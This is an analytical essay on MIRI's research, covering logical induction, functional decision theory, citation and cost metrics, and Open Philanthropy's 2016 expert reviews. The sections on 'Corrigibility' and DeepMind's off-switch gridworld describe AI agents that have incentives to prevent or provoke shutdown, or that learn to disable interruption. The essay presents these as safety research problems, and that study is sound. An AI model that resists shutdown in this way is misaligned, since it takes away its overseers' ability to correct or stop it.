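The same month, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) derived both abilities from a single criterion in *Logical Induction*. They first explain why ordinary probability theory can't do this. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Under the laws of probability, B is at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. A reasoner that obeys these laws must therefore be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit.

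According to the Dutch book argument, the classic defence of the laws of probability, anyone whose probabilities break those laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues keep this idea but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50 per cent means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems day by day, and traders try to profit from the reasoner's mistakes.

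Formally, a market is a computable sequence of price lists, each giving every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A trader is a strategy that an algorithm can compute in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency. Most sentences remain unsettled on any given day, so a trader's shares are valued under every assignment of true and false consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible profits grow without bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

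Late digits of π illustrate this constraint. Suppose that no efficient method predicts them, and that the reasoner keeps pricing shares in claims of the form "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader that sells one share for each such digit pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it makes 20 cents a share on average. If it sells only a few shares at a time and waits for the deductive process to settle them, it limits its losses while its profits keep growing. At a price of 2 cents, it could buy instead and make about 8 cents a share. Only prices close to 10 cents leave it nothing to exploit, and a logical inductor's prices for these claims approach 10 cents.

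The main theorem is that for any deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion. The algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, holds each to a budget and pools their orders. Each day it sets prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove from the criterion, among other properties, that logical inductors come to recognise patterns long before the deductive process confirms them, develop accurate beliefs about their own probabilities without falling into paradox, and become fully consistent in the limit. However, the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account".

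| Date | Version | Refereed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | The two preprints on arXiv | No |
| 6 August 2016 | Draft of an abridged version of *Logical Induction* | No |
| 12 September 2016 | Full paper on arXiv; abridged version as MIRI technical report 2016–2 | No |
| 21 September 2016 | Full paper on a report server for complexity theorists | No |
| 2017 | Short account at the TARK conference | Yes |
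| December 2017 | Fourth arXiv version of the full paper | No |
| November 2020 | Latest edit of the abridged version | No |

*Logical Induction* (2016) appeared in September on the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity as report TR16-154, which suggests that MIRI wanted theoretical computer scientists to read it. Scott Aaronson, a prominent member of that field, described it in *Stuff That's Happened* as a "major 130-page paper" on a question that readers of his blog had often raised.

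In October MIRI's staff said they were submitting the paper to journals and would announce any change in its status. It seems never to have passed journal review. MIRI's list of papers runs to 2025 and still shows the full paper as an arXiv preprint, though it gives the journals for Critch's and Kosoy's papers from the same year as that paper. The list has missed publications before, as with Grace's survey of AI researchers, but MIRI is unlikely to have overlooked a journal acceptance for its main mathematical result. It isn't clear whether journals rejected the paper or MIRI stopped submitting it.

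The paper's length was probably one obstacle. About fifty of its 130 pages are appendices, mostly proofs, and MIRI suggested that readers might start with the abridged version. A referee would have had to check a new formalism and dozens of theorems derived from it. The paper also had no obvious journal, because its problem comes from logic and philosophy, its criterion draws on the foundations of probability, and its proofs are about efficient computation.

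The paper that passed review, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), avoided these difficulties by omitting most of the material. Its title refers to logical omniscience, a long-standing problem for philosophers who study knowledge. The paper states the market definition, the criterion and the existence theorem, and refers readers to the long preprint for details. TARK's reviewers therefore accepted the idea and the statement of the result. That acceptance has some value, but it is little evidence that anyone refereed the full proofs.

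Later work has still built on logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) adapts its market to a related problem and calls it "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". That is high praise, but it comes from within the same small literature.

### Decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about what to do when someone has already predicted the choice. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a demon shows a participant two transparent boxes. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1 million if the demon predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the participant would take both. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because the participant can no longer change the contents and taking both is always worth $1,000 more. But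 if the demon is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average about $990,000 and people who take both average about $11,000. The main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), judges an act by what it is evidence for.

MIRI's alternative treats a choice as the output of a procedure, and holds that other things in the world, such as the demon's prediction, may depend on the same procedure. An agent should therefore ask which output would lead to the best results. In Newcomb's problem this means taking one box, even when the million is visible. Yudkowsky set out an early form of this view in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a working paper that MIRI released in November 2010 and edited in 2018.

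*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein's technical report 2014–7, deals with a difficulty in defining ideal decisions. If an agent is a deterministic program, its output is a mathematical fact. Asking what would have happened if it had chosen differently therefore means supposing that a mathematical truth is false, which philosophers call a counterpossible. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition is useless without better rules. Soares and Fallenstein presented an abridged version at AGI 2015, a sensible audience for it, which offered two attempts at such rules but no solution.

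In 2017 MIRI wrote two papers for philosophers on the same theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explained the theory at length under its new name, FDT, and compared it with causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) on a series of standard puzzles. Yudkowsky and Soares submitted the paper to a philosophy journal, and it had already been through one round of revisions when it reached Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory. He recommended that the journal allow a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

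Schwarz published his objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He doesn't normally publish referee reports, but made an exception because the two were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance within it. He separates his reasons for thinking the theory wrong from his reasons for not recommending publication, since he is "rarely convinced" by the published papers he reads.

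Schwarz's main reason for thinking functional decision theory (FDT) wrong is a case of blackmail in which someone can escape ruin by paying $1, once. FDT advises against paying, because people who refuse to pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. He argues that they may do better over a lifetime, but that once the blackmailer has made his demand, the person who pays is better off. He also argues that an engineer who wanted agents that resist blackmail wouldn't need a new decision theory, and could instead build causal decision theory (CDT) agents with a strong sense of pride.

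The referee report itself is mostly about whether the paper defined and defended its theory properly. Schwarz's most important complaints were these:

- **An unstable definition.** Much of the paper seems to ask what would happen if the agent took one box, as many versions of CDT do. Elsewhere it asks what would happen if FDT *recommended* taking one box. These questions have different answers, and only the second fits the theory's verdict on blackmail.
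- **No method for counterpossibles.** Yudkowsky and Soares flagged this as the main open question, but Schwarz thought they had said too little about it. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. On that reading FDT could recommend anything. He also asked whether supposing a different output for one problem leaves FDT's outputs for other problems unchanged.
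- **A doubtful theorem.** Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could adapt James Joyce's representation theorem, which derives CDT from simpler constraints on preference. Schwarz argued that FDT violates the theorem's opening conditions.
- **A circular test.** They claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on all "fair" problems. Schwarz found no definition of fairness that a defender of CDT or EDT would accept.
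- **Missing literature.** They did not mention Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which start from similar cases and reach similar conclusions.

He also found their criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". In particular, they discussed only Judea Pearl's relatively sketchy version of CDT and ignored the detailed versions by philosophers such as David Lewis and Brian Skyrms.

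A revision could resolve most of these complaints, and Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds. The exception is counterpossibles, which MIRI had been working on since at least 2014. The theory does not give definite answers in general without them.

Readers defended FDT in the blog's comments over the next few years, and one pointed out in 2022 that FDT's advice changes if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and the blackmailer targets people he expects to pay but misjudges a fraction e of payers and the same fraction of refusers. People who would refuse lose $100,000 × e on average, and people who would pay lose the demand × (1 − e). If he misjudges one person in a hundred, FDT recommends paying any demand up to about $1,010. It recommends refusing a $1 demand only if he errs less than about once in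 100,000 cases. Schwarz replied that FDT would still refuse to pay $1 if the blackmailer was reliable enough, and his post now describes the blackmailer as extremely reliable. Such a case is possible, but it is much more extreme than it looks.

Another defence, from the forum LessWrong, was that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a version of the victim that the blackmailer is imagining to make his prediction. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and saw no argument for treating the possibility as relevant. The 2022 commenter also compared decision problems to software tests and claimed that FDT passes all of them. Schwarz objected that CDT and EDT have precise formulations while FDT is only a sketch, and that someone has to decide what counts as passing. He added that the "hubris" of FDT's defenders was another reason academic philosophers had not taken it up.

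One case from the discussion did trouble Schwarz about CDT. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and a majority vote decides each command. Each autopilot can expect the other two to agree, so its own output makes no difference and CDT gives it no reason to choose the correct command. Schwarz acknowledged that it seems intuitive for each to choose as if it controlled the plane, and noted that EDT gives this result. But he and the commenter who raised the case suspected that FDT would do even worse, because evaluating a command under FDT means imagining a different past, and flying depends on responding to the actual one.

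*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a later essay, cites Schwarz's post as an exception to academic decision theorists' general silence about FDT. The theory did get into a good journal, though, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2020, ten years after *Timeless Decision Theory*. Levinstein and Soares argue for FDT using cases like the old puzzle that gives the paper its title. In the puzzle, Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in, so whichever city the man leans towards, CDT gives him a reason to prefer the other. According to MIRI, Soares's name came first on the 2017 workshop version and Levinstein's on the version edited for the journal.

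Levinstein is an academic philosopher and probably knew better than his co-author what referees in the field expect. Schwarz thought the main problem with *Functional Decision Theory* was that its presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". He did not think the journal had rejected it because its authors were outsiders or because the theory was too strange to print, and the article's acceptance supports him on this.

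## Output and citations against academic norms

### Papers per year and per dollar

Soares counted ten papers directly on MIRI's technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, a rate of eight a year. MIRI's 2015 budget was $1.65 million, so each paper cost a little over $200,000. This figure depends heavily on which papers are counted. The table below uses MIRI's budgets for 2014 to 2016 and assigns a quarter of the 2016 budget to the first quarter of that year.

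| Papers counted | Number | Budget | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the technical agendas, January 2015 to March 2016 | 10 | $2.09 million | $209,000 |
| All entries on MIRI's list, 2015 | 14 | $1.65 million | $118,000 |
| All entries, 2014–2016 | 43 | $4.35 million | $101,000 |
| Conference papers and journal articles, 2014–2016 | 14 | $4.35 million | $311,000 |

These figures overstate what the research cost, because the budget also paid for other things. Between August 2015 and autumn 2016 MIRI ran seven research workshops and a seminar series, sponsored a summer fellowship and the MIRIx groups, enlarged its operations team and moved to a bigger office. If only half the budget went on research, every cost in the table would halve. Some of the papers, however, cost MIRI very little because their authors earned their living elsewhere.

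Comparing MIRI's cost per paper with a university's would be no more reliable. A university pays its professors partly to teach, research grants often cover only part of their salaries, and graduate students do much of the work for low pay. MIRI had no students to teach and few sources of cheap labour, so its budget shows nearly the full cost of its research, unlike a typical grant.

Output per researcher is a fairer measure. MIRI had seven technical researchers in autumn 2016, three of them hired since August 2015, so it probably had about four for much of the period Soares counted. Eight papers a year works out to between one and two per researcher. One or two papers a year is normal for an active academic in mathematics or philosophy. Computer scientists usually publish more, often with several co-authors on each paper. MIRI's rate therefore looks ordinary for mathematics and philosophy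 and low for computer science.

That comparison overstates MIRI's output, though, because academics would not normally count technical reports. Five of MIRI's 2015 papers appeared in published conference proceedings, roughly one per researcher.

Other AI safety organisations are a closer comparison for MIRI than university departments. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI safety bibliographic database* (2020) collected research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change society. It includes 73 technical papers from 2019 linked to at least one of 17 safety organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. That is a little over four papers per organisation, about half MIRI's rate in 2015. The database covered preprints and white papers, so MIRI's technical reports would have qualified. However, the average is a rough benchmark because several of the 17 worked mainly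 on policy and their sizes differed greatly.

MIRI's output was thus not unusually low for its size. Paper counts don't measure quality, however, and they treat the 130-page *Logical Induction* and a three-page magazine article as equal. When Open Philanthropy assessed quality, it made a much less flattering comparison, with an unsupervised graduate student.

### Missing papers and split records

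Citation indexes lack many of MIRI's papers, so their counts leave out citations to those papers. SciSpace, a search service for research papers, lists 23 MIRI papers from 2014 to 2017, fewer than half of the 50 on MIRI's own list.

| Year | MIRI's list | SciSpace | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 | 4 | 24% |
| 2015 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| 2016 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2017 | 7 | 5 | 71% |

The share rose every year, probably because MIRI put more of its papers on arXiv and issued fewer as technical reports on its own website. The 2014 reports were the easiest for an index to miss.

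The computer science index dblp gives a similar result for Nate Soares, listing ten of the 20 entries under his name on MIRI's list for these four years. The missing ten include the Agent Foundations agenda and its supporting papers on logical uncertainty and on how an agent should model a world it is part of. dblp also omits *Cheating Death in Damascus*, his most prestigious publication, presumably because the index does not cover philosophy journals.

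The same page has two records for *Logical Induction*, which exists in four citable versions. An index that doesn't merge the versions will show a lower citation count for the main paper.

Title changes cause the same problem. The agenda was called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* until 2016. MIRI first released *Inductive Coherence* as *Uniform Coherence*, and dblp still lists it under the old title. Critch's article on cooperation between programs also had a different title before it was published in a journal.

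Larger indexes should miss fewer citations. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Breaking Down Barriers*, OpenAlex, an open index launched in 2022, holds more than twice as many works as either main commercial index, Scopus or Web of Science. Only Google Scholar is larger, although the Aberdeen writer considers it much less reliable. Riedel and Deibel used Google Scholar, which suits a field with many reports and preprints. They found that their software sometimes confused one paper with another, and they corrected those counts by hand.

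### How unevenly the citations fall

The five most cited MIRI papers on SciSpace have 145, 135, 95, 73 and 61 citations. SciSpace also gives totals for the people it associates with MIRI, which include work they did elsewhere.

| Author | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | 53 | 1,003 | 19 |
| Joshua Fox | 26 | 945 | 36 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 8 | 759 | 95 |
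| Bill Hibbard | 41 | 634 | 15 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | 4 | 446 | 112 |
| Kaj Sotala | 16 | 358 | 22 |
| Andrew Critch | 34 | 291 | 9 |
| Nate Soares | 15 | 212 | 14 |
| Scott Garrabrant | 25 | 194 | 8 |
| Abram Demski | 16 | 161 | 10 |
| Benya Fallenstein (two profiles) | 13 | 149 | 11 |
| Jessica Taylor | 13 | 135 | 10 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 5 | 21 | 4 |

Armstrong, Fox and Hibbard have almost half of the citations, and none of them was on MIRI's research staff in these years. Fox has no paper on MIRI's list for 2014–2017. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser have by far the most citations per paper, probably because of their general writing about AI risk, much of it from before 2014. The people who did most of the mathematics for the Agent Foundations agenda are in the lower half of the table, with 4 to 14 citations per paper.

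The totals also limit how many citations each paper can have, because a researcher's total can't be smaller than the count for any paper they co-wrote. SciSpace lists Fallenstein under two spellings, with 93 and 56 citations. So none of the top three papers can be Fallenstein's, which rules out *Corrigibility*, the Agent Foundations agenda and the grain of truth paper. Taylor's *Quantilizers* could be second only if her 12 other papers had no citations. *Logical Induction* can have at most 21 citations, the total for its co-author Benson-Tilsen. These limits hold only if the profiles are complete, which is doubtful because SciSpace has split one researcher into two.

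*Safely Interruptible Agents* is an obvious candidate for the top of SciSpace's list for MIRI, given Armstrong's large total, but it is also the paper for which MIRI has the weakest claim to credit. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the survey of AI researchers, probably isn't on the list, because its first author, Katja Grace, isn't among the people SciSpace includes under MIRI.

*Logical Induction* has 39 citations according to an April 2026 copy of Longterm Wiki's *Logical Inductors* page, nearly twice the maximum that SciSpace's figures allow. The page classes only one of them as "influential". That figure probably comes from Semantic Scholar, another index, which uses the label for citations where the earlier work matters substantially to the later one. On this evidence, most papers that cite MIRI's main mathematical result mention it without using it.

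Thirty-nine citations is still far more than most research gets. Rankless' *Data release* (2026), built on OpenAlex, covers 284 million publications, of which only about 103 million have been cited by another indexed work. But that baseline is very low because it includes every field, many decades and a lot of work that no specialist would consider a serious contribution.

The evidence on who cites MIRI's work is patchier, but the audiences clearly differ. Rankless' *Laurent Orseau* page lists 265 citations for the DeepMind co-author of *Safely Interruptible Agents*, many of them from papers on reinforcement learning. Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, so its totals should be lower than Google Scholar's. The decision theory work mostly interests philosophers. *Logical Induction* attracts the most interest in the small literature on logical uncertainty,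 much of which MIRI's staff and associates wrote.

### Adjusting for field and age

Raw citation counts favour older papers and larger fields. A paper from 2014 has had longer to collect citations than one from 2017, and far more papers could cite a machine learning paper than one in mathematical logic. Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type, so a score of 1 is average.

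The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) describes a new index of this kind, built on OpenAlex, with examples from medicine. Two studies have 27 and 25 citations, which most readers would treat as equal. After adjustment, the first is a high performer, but the second, a cancer trial from 2013, scores 0.74, below the index's range of 0.80 to 0.99 for a solid contribution.

It is difficult to compare MIRI's citations with academic norms because its papers are hard to assign to one field. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, put *Logical Induction* on arXiv under artificial intelligence, with cross-listings in logic and probability. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, gave an average of 33 citations for AI safety articles and 16 for AI articles. A later edition, the Observatory's *AI safety* page, uses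 data from December 2024 and gives averages of 45 and 21.

| Comparison group | Average citations | *Logical Induction* (39) relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, earlier edition | 33 | 1.2 |
| AI safety, December 2024 | 45 | 0.9 |
| All AI, earlier edition | 16 | 2.4 |
| All AI, December 2024 | 21 | 1.9 |

The 39 citations of *Logical Induction* can therefore look slightly disappointing or very good, depending on the comparison. None of these ratios is properly normalised, because the later averages cover articles from 2017 to 2022 and the paper is older. It had almost ten years to reach 39, so it would compare less well with AI papers of its own age. It would probably compare better with papers in mathematical logic, because logicians have fewer colleagues to cite them.

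The definition of "AI safety" matters just as much. The Observatory counts about 31,270 AI safety articles for 2017–2022, while Riedel and Deibel found about 360 pieces of research by safety organisations for 2016–2020. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap comes from the definition. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, and they left out work that people would probably have done anyway. Most of the Observatory's articles would fail that test, and a MIRI paper would be unusual among them.

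Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected to the effects of the narrower rule in comments on the database. The database included a paper on robust image recognition because some of its authors were at DeepMind, but omitted another by the same first author from the same year that had four times as many citations and would have topped the list for 2019. Steinhardt also thought that papers from a hypothetical small MIRI group working on software verification, with little response from academics, would get in more easily than influential work in the same area by university researchers. Riedel and Deibel, whose database was a side project, replied that they could not judge technical importance and would rather exclude both kinds of paper. Any average for the field depends on such decisions about what to include.

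Averages are also a poor guide to a typical paper, because a few highly cited papers raise them. An alternative is to measure the share of papers that rank in the most cited tenth for their publication year, which adjusts for age and limits the effect of those few papers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses this method to compare countries, and reports that authors at American organisations contributed to 30 per cent of AI safety articles and 44 per cent of the top tenth. A similar calculation for MIRI would need reliable citation counts for every paper, which are difficult to get because of gaps in the indexes.

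Juric, Sandic and Brcic noted in *AI safety* (2020) that there were surveys of the field's research but no quantitative account of it. Riedel and Deibel published one later that year, but warned: "The drawbacks to quantifying research output by counting papers or citations are massive." In their view, citations measure how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance. Citation totals varied so widely between organisations that Riedel and Deibel had to add an enlarged version of their chart to make the smaller totals visible.

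Citation counts also leave out discussion on forums, where much of the response to MIRI's work took place. Taylor's quantilizers are an example. A quantilizer that picks from the top one per cent of ordinary actions makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as it would ordinarily be. If some actions cause hidden harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour, however the harm is distributed.

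The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* generalizes Taylor's original setting to cases where more is known about the hidden costs. For instance, someone who writes down a goal for an AI system may forget some possible failures but is unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make. The post also relies on an argument by Vanessa Kosoy that Taylor's theorems give the best possible guarantee in the original setting. Citations are supposed to record this sort of follow-up work, but Google Scholar counts none for such posts. Of the 358 web items in Riedel and Deibel's database, 161 come from LessWrong and two related forums.

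### The reception of "Corrigibility"

*Corrigibility* is the best test of whether a paper's venue predicts its influence. MIRI issued it as a technical report in 2014, and it appeared at a AAAI workshop in January 2015. MIRI said the paper described "a new problem area". Robert Miles suggested the word in May 2014, in reply to a request from Yudkowsky on Facebook. The Future of Humanity Institute, where co-author Stuart Armstrong worked, also lists the paper among its publications.

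*Corrigibility* (Soares and three co-authors, 2015) studies a simple version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. It looks for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would make the agent shut down safely when someone presses the button and not try to prevent or cause the press. The same function should also make the agent ensure that any subsystems it builds, and any later version of itself, behave the same way.

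The obvious design scores the agent on its ordinary task if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from the task and 4 from shutting down. It would lose 6 points if somebody pressed the button, so it will give up anything less than that to stop people reaching it. If its designers raise the reward for shutting down to 15, it has a reason to get the button pressed. To remove both incentives, they would have to keep the shutdown reward exactly equal to the score the agent expects from its task, which changes with the agent's prospects.

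Armstrong's idea of utility indifference makes the adjustment automatically. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

correction = (best expected score from the task) − (best expected score from shutting down)

In the example the correction is 6, so the agent gets 10 points either way and has no reason to interfere with the button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, because it still expects 10 points if the wiring fails or if it builds a subsystem that ignores the button. That violates the last requirement. Soares and his co-authors found no proposal that met all their requirements and described the problem as "wide-open".

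"Corrigibility" (2015) proved worth publishing even though it left its problem unsolved. Holtman, who has also worked on corrigible designs, considers the paper's criteria its main historical contribution and the design presented after them a failed attempt. He made the point while correcting another researcher's draft, which compared a new approach with the 2015 one and omitted Armstrong as an author.

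Later researchers have kept returning to the criteria, sometimes to replace them. *Winners of AI alignment awards research contest* describes an entry on shutdown whose authors say they can construct, for every earlier corrigibility algorithm, a case in which it behaves unsafely. They suggest three other requirements. The agent should obey an instruction to shut down. It should be vigilant, meaning that the people in charge will give the instruction when it is needed. It should also be cautious, avoiding activities that would end in disaster if it stopped halfway, such as juggling dynamite.

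Theorists were still building on "Corrigibility" (2015) in 2025. They generalised its results on agents that resist shutdown and combined them with Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption. One newer result is that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that a hacker might have altered, whether it will stay safe, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The term "corrigibility" has also spread beyond the original problem. Some researchers use it for a machine that obeys a stop button, and others for one that keeps learning what people want. Many people who use the term may never have read the paper, and citation counts don't include their use of it.

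The venue can't explain how often *Corrigibility* is cited. A year later, Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented their model of resource-seeking AI at an AAAI workshop on much the same subject, and that paper has at most 21 citations, which is Benson-Tilsen's total on SciSpace. *Corrigibility* had the advantage of naming a problem that others could work on without accepting the rest of MIRI's programme. It is only one paper, though, and an unusually successful one.

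### Influence through machine learning

DeepMind provides a clearer example of MIRI's ideas reaching mainstream research. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) introduced nine small test worlds called gridworlds, in which an agent moves around a chessboard-like grid. The agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance score measures whether it also behaved safely.

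DeepMind's off-switch environment uses the set-up of *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The agent must cross a warehouse to reach a goal, and it may be interrupted on one of its routes. It can press a button that prevents the interruption, but an agent that learns to do this gets a lower performance score. This turned Orseau and Armstrong's theory into an experiment that any machine learning student could run on a laptop. But Orseau co-wrote the DeepMind paper, and Leike had been first author of the grain of truth paper. The idea entered DeepMind's research through people who had already worked on it, so this is weak evidence that researchers with no previous connection to the work were persuaded by MIRI's papers.

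Leike, Krakovna and Orseau wrote that most technical safety research had so far been theoretical, and that they were building on "a recent shift towards empirical testing". For that shift, they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, including Steinhardt and former MIRI associate Paul Christiano. It described five problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from causing damage that its reward doesn't cover, and suggested experiments on each.

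*Concrete Problems* was a preprint that never appeared in a journal or conference, yet researchers have cited it thousands of times. MIRI's machine learning agenda, a technical report released the same summer, also listed open problems for machine learning researchers. Its first author, Taylor, has 135 citations on SciSpace for all her papers combined. Neither document had passed peer review, so peer review does not explain the gap. *Concrete Problems* came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley who were already known in machine learning, and it proposed experiments that a reader could start on with the tools of the time. MIRI's agenda had neither advantage to the same degree.

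## The expert reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned

Citation counts show how many researchers noticed MIRI's papers, but not what specialists thought after reading one closely. The best evidence of that comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and organised its own version of peer review, with no publication decision involved. The reviewers judged whether the work was sound and how hard it would have been for someone else to do, and some also judged whether it would help to make AI safer.

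### How the review worked

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would be likely to contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have collaborated on. Because of these requests, the selection was not quite the one MIRI would have made to give the best impression of its work.

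All five results belonged to the part of the Agent Foundations agenda that MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which is about how an ideal system would reason and make decisions. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, had already passed review at ITP, the conference on proof assistants. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* were the two preprints on logical uncertainty from April 2016. *Optimal Predictors*, on the same subject, was an unfinished draft by Kosoy. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential.

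| Result | State in mid-2016 | Outside reviews | Internal reviews | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Conference paper | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | Unfinished draft | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Preprint | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Preprint | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | Presented in person | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The table lists only seven outside reviews for these eight people, and Open Philanthropy does not explain why. The HOL paper got one outside reviewer because so few people had the background to judge it. Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei wrote the internal reviews, two for each of the four papers. Christiano also reviewed logical induction, along with Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on risks from AI.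 One of the four advisers did not agree to publication, which is probably why one internal review of each preprint is missing from the public set.

All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they had already publicly endorsed a different approach from MIRI's. This matters when weighing their opinions on which research was worth doing, but it doesn't make their judgement of MIRI's mathematics suspect.

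The outside reviewers filled in a form about novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity. It included a scale for how hard the results would be to reproduce, from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work for one of the few people in the field who could do it. The reviewers did not have to consider AI risk. The question on significance was only whether the results shed light on good reasoning under deductive limitations, which was MIRI's own description of the subject. The advisers had to say whether the work addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

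Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered, and had many conversations with its staff. When the reviews were in, he met the advisers for a day to discuss them, joined by Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director.

### The HOL paper

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best in the reviews. It concerns software that may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Each new version must check its successor in the same way, so it matters how far a logic can establish that its own proofs are reliable. A sufficiently strong consistent logic can't do so completely, because Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that it can't prove its own consistency.

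In Fallenstein and Kumar's approach, trust decreases with each replacement. A program that must survive n rounds of replacement assumes that n nested inaccessible cardinals exist, and its successor assumes only n − 1. These cardinals are infinite sets so large that ordinary set theory can't prove they exist. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that if a statement can be proved in a copy of HOL built inside HOL by assuming n of these cardinals, the statement is true, provided that n + 1 of them exist. Their software proves theorems of this kind automatically.

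The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) knew of no earlier system that could support a tower of any chosen height inside general-purpose proof software. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it takes both mathematical logic and serious programming. The reviewer thought one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, but that planning it required some real conceptual leaps. The reviewer also found the paper exceptionally well written.

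The reviewer made two substantial criticisms. Fallenstein and Kumar had used self-updating software as their motivation without trying their method on any, and they did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such software would need. The reviewer advised them to organise the next project around one concrete program. Soares agreed, and said Kumar was leading a follow-on project that was going slowly because HOL needed more development.

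The advisers were less enthusiastic about the paper's value for safety. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected advanced AI to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when useful, and thought a system that did run on proofs could get by with simpler measures, such as adding a finite number of trust axioms. The other adviser also doubted that the obstacle was real, but called the paper a meaningful step forward and rated it about as promising as the other safety proposals they had seen.

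Soares replied that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers. It hoped to push makers of verification tools towards tools that can handle adaptive systems. He accepted that a finite stock of trust axioms works in a sense, but thought it treated a symptom of the real problem, which was that the best available models of abstract reasoning break down when a reasoner has to think about itself.

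### "Inductive Coherence"

*Inductive Coherence* describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical claim and revises these probabilities as it computes for longer. The probabilities eventually converge to a set that obeys the laws of probability, but they must also meet requirements before then. For example, if each claim in a list implies the next, the probability that the algorithm gives the nth claim at its nth step must also converge.

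One outside reviewer asked why anyone should care about lists of that kind. The reviewer found the general problem very interesting and the theorems apparently correct, but could not see how the result would help a real decision maker. The algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, and a reasoner that has to stop early can't tell how far its current probability is from the final one. It is also unclear what the final probability means for a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers with much the same reaction, and described the authors as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities". The problems in those papers had not excited the reviewer either, but the reviewer had not read them carefully and advised taking that opinion with a large grain of salt.

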